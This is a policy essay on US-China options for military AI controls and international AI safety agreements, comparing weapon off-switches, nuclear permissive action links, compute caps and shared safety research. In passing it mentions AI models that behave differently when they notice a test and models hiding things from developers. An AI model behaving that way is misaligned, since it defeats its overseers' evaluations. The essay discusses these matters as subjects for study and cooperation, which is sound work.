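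Limits on area and time keep a weapon from attacking things its commander never considered. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere within about 560 square kilometres, an area that might also contain buses and friendly vehicles. After five minutes, the area would be only 35 square kilometres. A strict time limit removes much of the danger, but it also lets the enemy hide until it expires.

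A deactivation control lets people stop a weapon if it picks the wrong target or if a ceasefire begins. It usually needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A drone that abandons its attack when it loses contact is easy to defeat, but nobody can recall one that continues. Just Security reports that when Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets but the drones could finish the attack after losing their signal. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's limits must break off or ask for instructions, so it will miss some targets.

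Training keeps operators from misunderstanding a weapon or trusting it too much. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that before the loss of the F/A-18, an officer ordered the Patriot launchers readied but did not intend them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. Careful human checks also limit how many weapons each person can control. If 60 drones each found one target a minute and each check took a person 20 seconds, the swarm would need 20 operators.

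Militaries sometimes accept the drawbacks of human oversight without a treaty requiring it. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission under loose supervision, but the company's head said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best precedent for such measures is the permissive action link (PAL), a switch inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts, and designers placed the switch deep inside the weapon so that a thief could not easily bypass it. The crew normally receives the code from higher command only with the order to fire.

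The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) partly because it kept nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on its allies' aircraft. The National Security Archive quotes their purpose as preventing "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President John F. Kennedy decided to obtain the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces.

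A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. A lock called a permissive action link (PAL) makes unauthorised use less likely, but it can also fail after a genuine order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness." According to doc.surf's *Permissive action link*, an online encyclopedia entry, the armed forces also feared losing their independence. The US Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles for decades because a crew out of contact could not have received a code. PALs served American interests whatever the Soviet Union did, but a president still had to impose them on reluctant commanders.

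### Why Washington told Moscow about the locks

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, also described the locks publicly in a December 1962 speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The United States acted out of self-interest, since a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have done as much damage as one launched on Moscow's orders.

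Bucknall and colleagues explain that early PALs were simple enough for the Americans to describe without revealing sensitive information about their weapons. The locks also did not make Soviet missiles more accurate or powerful. Because the Soviets could build their own locks from the idea, they did not have to trust American parts.

Sharing is sometimes harder. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but decided not to share its PALs, The New York Times reported in 2007. American officials saw legal obstacles, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

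Some AI controls resemble the early permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington could, for example, explain to Beijing how a drone checks that an order came from the right commander, without revealing how the drone finds its targets. But explaining how to test whether a drone can recognise camouflaged tanks could help China build a deadlier drone.

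### American rules and the pressure for speed

Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve many of them twice, before formal development and again before forces put them into service. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks do not need this review. All weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the United States has deliberately left vague because the right level depends on the situation.

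Even the Pentagon sometimes describes the directive inaccurately. An official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out in 2022 that the earlier version neither used the phrase nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version did not change this.

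Rules can also make it easier to build weapons. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons turned a vague approval process into one that officials could follow, without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not cover the CIA. It also wanted the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers, which the directive allows in cases of urgent military need. The directive also exempts cyber weapons, although AI is already useful in cyberattacks.

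On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but also for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The memorandum requires a yearly review of the directive, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

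A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a hasty revision. He warned that poorly tested weapons could kill American troops. An enemy might also trick such a weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, which could then close its bases to American forces. This argument for caution would hold even if China accepted no limits.

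Some senators want to make the existing precautions harder to remove. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would put the directive's review process into law and create a record of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also have an office check whether autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

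Hegseth is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7 and wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. These deadlines discourage long tests, though they don't require anyone to skip one.

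The pace of war can also weaken human review. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran in 2026, or one every 86 seconds. At that pace a human check can easily become a formality, even though planners had probably chosen many of the targets earlier and several teams can work at once. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency relaying Western media reports, a revised American targeting doctrine says that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems.

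### Chinese doubts about military AI

Chinese military writers have some of the same worries. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. The writers discussed poor data, inadequate testing and vulnerable networks, and some doubted that commanders could trust AI systems. The military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, has argued that AI should support commanders' decisions, not replace them.

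China also has a political reason for caution. The Communist Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces, so a weapon that ignored orders would be a political problem as well as a military one. Chinese leaders would have reason to want secure chains of command and working off switches even if the United States had no military AI.

But that motive may not lead to strict limits. In 2022 China proposed to other governments a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined partly as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. On the usual reading, any weapon with an off switch would escape the ban. Journal articles are also weaker evidence than a binding directive, because they show what their authors worry about rather than what the Chinese military requires before it uses a weapon.

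### Declarations that neither rival signed

China did not endorse a US-led statement in favour of reliable military AI, though such a statement should be easy to agree on if both militaries want reliable AI. The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It asks governments to test military AI, train the people who use it, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty countries endorsed it.

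The United States and China have both stopped endorsing the texts produced by the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both endorsed the first summit's text in 2023, only the United States endorsed the Seoul declaration in 2024, and neither endorsed the text of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The 2026 text recommends risk assessments, robust testing, training and clear chains of command. At the summit, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine. More than 60 had endorsed the Seoul declaration, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

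The reliability measures were probably not the obstacle to agreement. Just Security reports that China rejected the Seoul declaration mainly because of its nuclear clause. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* recounts that in 2026 a Chinese delegate still promised more exchanges and cooperation on military AI. The United States already has more detailed rules of its own. A government can want a precaution for its own forces and still refuse to promise it to others, because a promise invites complaints and may make it harder to change course.

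### When a safer weapon is a stronger weapon

Reliability adds to military power, so these measures are not wholly separate from the rivalry. Suppose a commander will use a drone swarm only if the chance of its attacking friendly troops is below 1 percent. At 3 percent, the swarm stays in storage. If better testing and repairs lower the chance to 0.5 percent, the commander can use it against the enemy. A country that taught its rival how to make these improvements would be safer from accidents but more exposed to deliberate attack.

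Even PALs had some of this effect. Because the locks kept the weapons under American control, the United States could spread the weapons more widely in Europe, making them harder for the Soviets to destroy or capture all at once. A rival that learned about the locks could have done the same. Sharing the idea was still sensible because the Soviet Union already had nuclear missiles it could use, so the locks reduced the risk of unauthorised launch without adding much to Soviet power. The case is different for an AI weapon that its owner does not yet trust enough to use.

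Self-interest also gives commanders less reason to prevent harm to other people than to their own forces. The directive says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, not achieving the lowest possible risk. Suppose another round of testing causes a delay that a commander considers as bad as 10 units of harm to friendly forces, and prevents 4 units of harm to those forces and 20 to foreign civilians. A commander who counts only friendly losses will skip the test. It is worthwhile only to a commander who weighs harm to foreign civilians at more than 30 percent of harm to friendly forces.

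Early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military site. NOTUS attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data, so the weapon may have worked as designed. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability. But he also wants Congress to guarantee that humans remain central to decisions about using force. Both views make sense if militaries reliably want weapons that work but don't always check whether they have the right target.

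Some harm to others also hurts the country that causes it. Gallego's warning about bases is one example. Xiao points out another in *Beyond the AI Race*: a rival might mistake a malfunction for a coordinated attack. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship by accident, the two countries could end up in a war neither wanted. Each therefore has some interest in the reliability of the other's military systems, especially where their forces operate close together.

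### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 tested which controls the American military would accept. Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to change its contract. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

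Anthropic and the Pentagon had similar stated aims on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. The Pentagon said it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limit on such weapons would have restricted the Pentagon little at the time. The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a company decide what the military could do.

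An agreement that OpenAI announced within hours of Trump's order supports this reading. Under its published terms, the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, and a little over three months later Trump ordered it to revise Directive 3000.09.

The same June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into a general rule. No company may be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it significantly without the government's approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A military reason for the rule is that a commander cannot rely on a model that its maker may withdraw during a war. The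 United States attacked Iran the day after Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic, and its forces reportedly still used Claude.

The Anthropic dispute is limited evidence because it is a single case, it also concerned surveillance, and Trump's advisers had been criticising the company's politics for months. But the military's resistance decades earlier to PALs, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, had a similar cause: commanders disliked depending on a code that somebody else held. They eventually accepted the locks, though from a president who was already their commander-in-chief.

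Militaries seem readier to accept controls that keep weapons under their own chain of command than controls that let an outsider overrule it. Washington and Beijing could therefore each adopt secure command links and off switches, and perhaps exchange basic ideas about them, as long as each built its own. Each would probably resist giving the other a veto over its weapons even more strongly than the Pentagon resisted Anthropic's limits.

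## Which international measures would shift the capability balance?

An off switch that each army builds for itself takes nothing from either country. Wider proposals for handling AI's dangers range from emergency alerts to a worldwide halt, and they differ greatly in what they would do to the capability balance. Four questions help to sort them:

- Does the measure slow down either country's AI?
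- Does it slow one country more than the other?
- What know-how or secrets does it pass to the rival?
- Would a country gain much by cheating?

A measure that slows neither country and reveals no information is hard to call a concession. If a measure would slow both countries equally but either could gain by cheating, its effect on the capability balance depends on how well compliance can be verified.

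### Caps, cuts and halts

A limit on computing power can shift the balance between the two countries or preserve it, depending on how it is set. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States has 5 units of computing power and China has 1. A cap of 3 units per country would reduce only the American total, and the ratio would fall from 5:1 to 3:1. If both countries instead cut their computing power by 20 percent, they would have 4 units and 0.8, and the ratio would stay at 5:1.

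The effect on research would be smaller, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that quadrupling a laboratory's research compute only doubles its speed. On that assumption, the cap would slow American research by about 23 percent without slowing Chinese research, while the equal cut would slow both by about 11 percent.

These effects would change over time. If China doubled its compute every year, it would reach the cap and draw level with the United States in a little over a year and a half. An equal cut followed by equal growth would keep the ratio at 5 to 1, but Beijing might see that as a loss if it expected to catch up, which it has some reason to do. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmarks in early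 October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

The effect of a halt on the gap depends on whether it caps capabilities at the frontier or freezes each country at its current level. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries agree not to go beyond the current American frontier for six months. American developers would stop while Chinese developers kept going, and by the end China would be only one month behind. If both countries instead froze their models at current capabilities, the gap would still be seven months.

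The gap might close more slowly in practice than in this example, because the follower in Gan's model learns much of what it knows from a leader that is still advancing. But Gan also finds that slowing down alone can be dangerous. If the follower keeps racing, some domestic rules, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance worldwide. This happens because the rules slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up with a very capable system of its own.

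An agreement to report accidents, by contrast, would leave compute at 5 and 1 and the gap at seven months.

Proposed caps on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which specify a limit. The strictest would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, while the two loosest would allow up to 10^27. Training DeepSeek's V3 model in 2024 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, so the strictest cap would stop frontier training in both the US and China. A cap of 10^27 would at first restrict only the country whose developers had reached that scale.

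The two loosest proposals also limit processing speed, one to 10^20 operations a second and the other to 10^19. A violator would need about 116 days to reach 10^27 operations at the higher speed but more than three years at the lower one, which would give monitors much longer to notice.

### The risks of sharing safety research

Many of the milder proposals involve sharing knowledge instead of limiting anything. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks that rivals run when they cooperate on technical safety research:

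- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, which a country would dislike if it wanted such gains for itself.
- It could improve the rival's AI more than the country's own.
- It could expose other secrets. To study how AI might attack a country's computer networks, for example, researchers may need to know where those networks are weak.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

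They then rate four areas of research against these risks:

| | More capable AI everywhere | Greater gains for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
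| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing a training run used. Confirming a claim does not make a model better, and the partners can limit the checks to things they both already know about. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The risks are higher in the other two columns because designing checks for chips may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and a partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find such flaws.

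Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They score best because they mostly record what everyone already knows, and writing them requires no access to a rival's systems. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have pushed favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that world trade rules then help justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. They consider such abuse the exception.

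Infrastructure means shared tools and computers for safety research. These have many uses, so a partner could use a shared computing cluster for harmful work. A partner could also tamper with the cluster, and connecting it to existing national systems could reveal how those systems work. But partners could see how the others were using the cluster, which would make it harder for one of them to gain a secret advantage. Some testing software, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, carries much less risk.

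Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. They can indirectly improve models, because a difficult test gives developers a target. Good testers also need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. Tests for weapons risks are even more sensitive, because writing them requires specialist knowledge of weapons.

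Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier places to start, though they don't advise against the other two. The ratings are their own judgements and don't account for how much good the cooperation would do. They cover research on verification, not verification itself, which is much more intrusive. American and Chinese engineers could design a way to measure training runs without entering each other's data centres, but once the two governments used it, they would face Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspections that reveal too much.

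### Where the two countries already agree

Talks on a topic that is safe to discuss can still fail if the two governments want different things. Saad Siddiqui, who led the work on risks with Ben Bucknall, also worked on *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study of where American and Chinese views overlap. It compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers. The study left out international declarations to focus on what each country said to audiences at home.

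Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed. Two of them separately judged whether the overlap on each topic was strong, moderate or weak, then settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate a rate of agreement, so it is hard to know how closely other researchers' ratings would match.

The overlap was strong on unreliable systems, on telling users how AI works, on using AI to improve safety, and on consulting companies and experts. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, outside audits and licensing. It was weak on "input controls", which include restrictions on computing power. This is unsurprising, because the United States was already restricting China's supply of advanced chips.

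Both countries wanted developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, but they tended to look for different things. Biden's 2023 executive order called for testing whether AI made it easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A benchmark from a Chinese government think tank grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a model should not produce.

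These findings are now old. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and many of those came from the order that Trump revoked in 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying, so Chinese testing has probably moved closer to American practice since the ratings were made. The ratings are therefore better evidence of which subjects the two countries could discuss than of what either government would accept today.

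### Why start with testing?

The Straits Times reported that Bessent expects the new dialogue to cover model testing. Evaluations are one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder, and Siddiqui and colleagues found only moderate agreement on them. Including model testing makes more sense if officials plan to exchange testing procedures, which would be closer to protocols than to joint tests.

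How much shared methods for testing AI models give away depends on the details. Advice on keeping test questions out of a model's training data would reveal little. But a set of prompts that drew out all the information a model had on making viruses more infectious could help a rival get more from its own models, and would show which steps American scientists consider most dangerous.

According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan suggested some safer subjects for exchanges at a Brookings panel in October: how to assess the risk of losing control, how to test models that behave differently when they notice a test, and how to build sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers try out a model. Bucknall and colleagues likewise think it is less risky to cooperate on evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model than on evaluating the model itself. A laboratory can explain how it checks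 a sandbox for gaps without revealing what the model inside can do.

At the same panel, Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing" of information about incidents, starting with cases that are already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable framework yet, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred to start with standards, principles and guidelines.

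### The main proposals compared

The answers to the four questions look roughly like this:

| Measure | Does it slow AI? | Does it slow one country more? | What does the rival learn? | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident alerts** | No | No | What went wrong, and something about the model | Little: hiding an accident avoids embarrassment |
| **Shared definitions** | No | No | Almost nothing | No |
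| **Safety protocols** | Slightly, if companies follow them | Only if one country ignores them | Mostly what is already public | A little: skipping steps saves time |
| **Evaluation methods** | No | No, but the side with weaker tests gains more | Ways to draw out a model's abilities, possibly weapons knowledge | Somewhat: a country can keep its best methods |
| **Security of model weights** | It slows anyone who relies on theft | Probably China | Little from general standards, much from details | Yes: stealing a model saves a lot of work |
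| **Action against criminal misuse** | Not usually | China, if it restricts open models | Evidence and how investigators got it | Sometimes: a state may protect useful hackers |
| **Compute limits** | Yes | It depends on the design | The size and use of data centres | Yes |
| **A halt to superintelligence** | Yes, at the frontier | The leader, unless both freeze in place | Where the chips are and how developers use them | Very much, if the winner could dominate |

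The incident channel cannot work well without shared definitions. Bucknall and colleagues want a common definition of an incident, and rules on how serious an incident must be to require a report, what the report should contain and who should receive it. A country could agree to all of this without changing how it trains its models.

Crime is another area where cooperation is relatively easy. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, even while competing over technology. Experts cited by Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, see similar potential in cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China steals AI.

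Measures against criminal misuse of AI could favour one country, depending on their details. Sharing the names of gangs that use AI to write malware would barely affect the capability balance. A ban on openly releasing models that criminals could misuse would affect it more, because most leading Chinese models are open and the strongest American ones are not.

### Protecting models from theft

Securing model weights looks like an ideal shared interest, since neither government wants criminals to steal a dangerous model. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about theft in both countries' documents, including a report by the Chinese company Tencent on protecting weights within an organisation. Bucknall and colleagues treat security standards as part of protocols, the area of cooperation they rate as lowest-risk, as long as the partners keep their actual defences secret.

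Their ratings cover what the partners reveal to each other while writing a standard, but not how the standard affects the rivalry once everyone follows it. If Chinese developers gain more from American models than Americans gain from Chinese ones, better security on both sides will slow China more. In Gan's model, too, a follower that learns less from the leader takes longer to catch up. Beijing might also suspect that a standard on securing weights was meant to discourage open models, whose weights anyone can download.

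The two governments could agree on a security standard that stops criminals but not intelligence agencies. Both could then keep spying on each other, and rivals have signed many agreements without giving up espionage. The American lead would remain about as exposed to Chinese spies as before, so Washington would still want American laboratories to exceed the standard.

### When safety research improves the models

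Some safety techniques also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. This training makes models less likely to produce harmful material and better at following instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

Sharing such a technique does not necessarily change the balance. Suppose the leader's AI scores 100 and the follower's scores 90. If they jointly develop a new method that improves both by 2 percent, the scores rise to 102 and 91.8, and the ratio stays the same. If the leader already uses the method and shares it, only the follower improves, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.2.

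The leader might still want to share the method. Suppose the follower's AI has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster that would do the leader 100 units of harm, and the method reduces that chance to 3 percent. Sharing it would then reduce the leader's expected harm by 1 unit but shrink its lead by 1.8 points. The leader should share if it values each point at less than about 0.56 units. A government that expects a small lead to become decisive would value each point much more highly and keep the method to itself.

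Sheehan imagines a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. Most governments would readily share it, but in practice nobody can measure either effect so exactly beforehand. A method that makes an agent more reliable may barely change its test scores, yet a company may then be willing to let the agent run a power station. Likewise, a military may be willing to use a drone swarm only after it has been made safer.

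New research is easier to share than old secrets because neither country has it yet. Research that is useful mainly for catching failures is also easier to share. A method for detecting when a model is hiding something from its developers might be nearly as safe to share as the early locks on nuclear weapons, although even this could help a developer fix the model and sell it.

### Are the harmless measures too weak?

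The measures that would shift the capability balance least would do little to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. In a November 2026 column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

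*The Closing Window* warns that containing dangerous capabilities once they exist may be prohibitively difficult, and that not training the dangerous models would be far easier. To keep this option, a government would need to be able to stop large training runs, track new chips, monitor how developers use them, and restrict research that would get around the limits. Other countries would need to be able to verify all of this.

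How serious the weakness is depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be. Gan borrows a scenario in which development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a system of risk assessments with a government limit reduces this to about 40 percent. These figures are illustrative judgements, but if they were even roughly right, alerts and shared definitions would be far from adequate. Those measures might do much of what is needed if the real chance were 1 percent and most of it came from accidents that good procedures could prevent.

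Stronger measures are also harder to keep simple. *How to Catch a GPU* attributes the cap of 10^24 operations to Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Their treaty would also have officials monitor training runs of 10^22 operations or more. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a 10^22-operation run in about a week, so the monitoring would reach far beyond the largest companies. Inspectors could also see the training data, subject to restrictions.

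A cap on computing alone would not be enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how much computing researchers needed to discover past improvements in AI, and finds that caps alone are unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically. Developers could thus keep getting more from the computing they were allowed. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well. Governments would have to monitor scientists' work to enforce this, and it is much harder to verify that nobody is doing forbidden research than that nobody is using 100,000 chips.

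Developers might also split a large run between smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a run that needs 100,000 H100s being split between 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30 percent more, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it. Monitors would then have to watch many more buildings, including ones that look too small to matter.

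### Pairing and proportion

A strong limit doesn't have to shift the balance, though. In the example with 5 units of compute against 1, a cap of 3 cut American compute by 40 percent and left China's unchanged. If both countries instead cut their compute by 40 percent, the United States would still fall to 3 units, but China would fall to 0.6, and the ratio would stay at 5 to 1.

Governments can also pair two limits that fall on different countries. Suppose a cap on the largest training runs costs the United States 4 and China 1, while a limit on open frontier models costs China 4 and the United States 1. Each measure also reduces the danger by an amount worth 3 to both countries. The net results would be:

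| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap on training runs only** | −1 | +2 |
| **Limit on open models only** | +2 | −1 |
| **Both** | +1 | +1 |

If the measures were proposed separately, Washington would reject the cap and Beijing would reject the limit on open models. Together, they would leave both countries better off by the same amount, so neither would have a reason to refuse, even if it put a high weight on relative gains in Grieco's formula. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to negotiate limits on missile defences and offensive missiles together.

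The pairing would be awkward to enforce because open model releases are public, while a secret training run may leave little public trace. Washington could therefore check China's side more easily than Beijing could check America's, and Beijing would probably want access to American data centres in return. The two governments would also have to agree on how much each was giving up, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own sacrifice.

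A proportional limit has the opposite weakness, because it would keep China behind the United States. The countries could make the deal fairer to China by letting the ratio narrow gradually, but Gan's model suggests that this would make cheating harder to deter. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

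A pause becomes harder to maintain over time because the countries keep adding chips while their models don't improve, so a country that cheated could catch up faster. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. Limiting the growth of computing power as well as training runs should slow this decline.

Safety research can also make a pause last longer. In Gan's example, the deal lasts more than twenty-five months instead of nearly nineteen if both countries carry out matching safety research during the pause and can verify that they are doing it. The research makes continued cooperation more valuable and a secret advance less tempting. Cooperation on safety looks too weak by itself, but it could therefore help a stronger agreement last.

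Chips might one day enforce such an agreement themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small processor to each AI chip that could prove or restrict what the chip does. They discuss using it for a "balance of power guarantee", under which no country could get too far ahead. Neither the US nor China would want to rely on a processor the other had designed, so the paper suggests using two, one from each side, and having the chip lock if the two disagreed.

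They also want inspectors to take apart a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If a country had secretly altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. With 5,000 altered chips, the chance would exceed 99 percent. A large illegal training run would need many such chips, so the inspections could work quite well against it. But a thief might need to tamper with only one chip to extract a finished model, and the inspectors would miss that chip 999 times out of 1,000.
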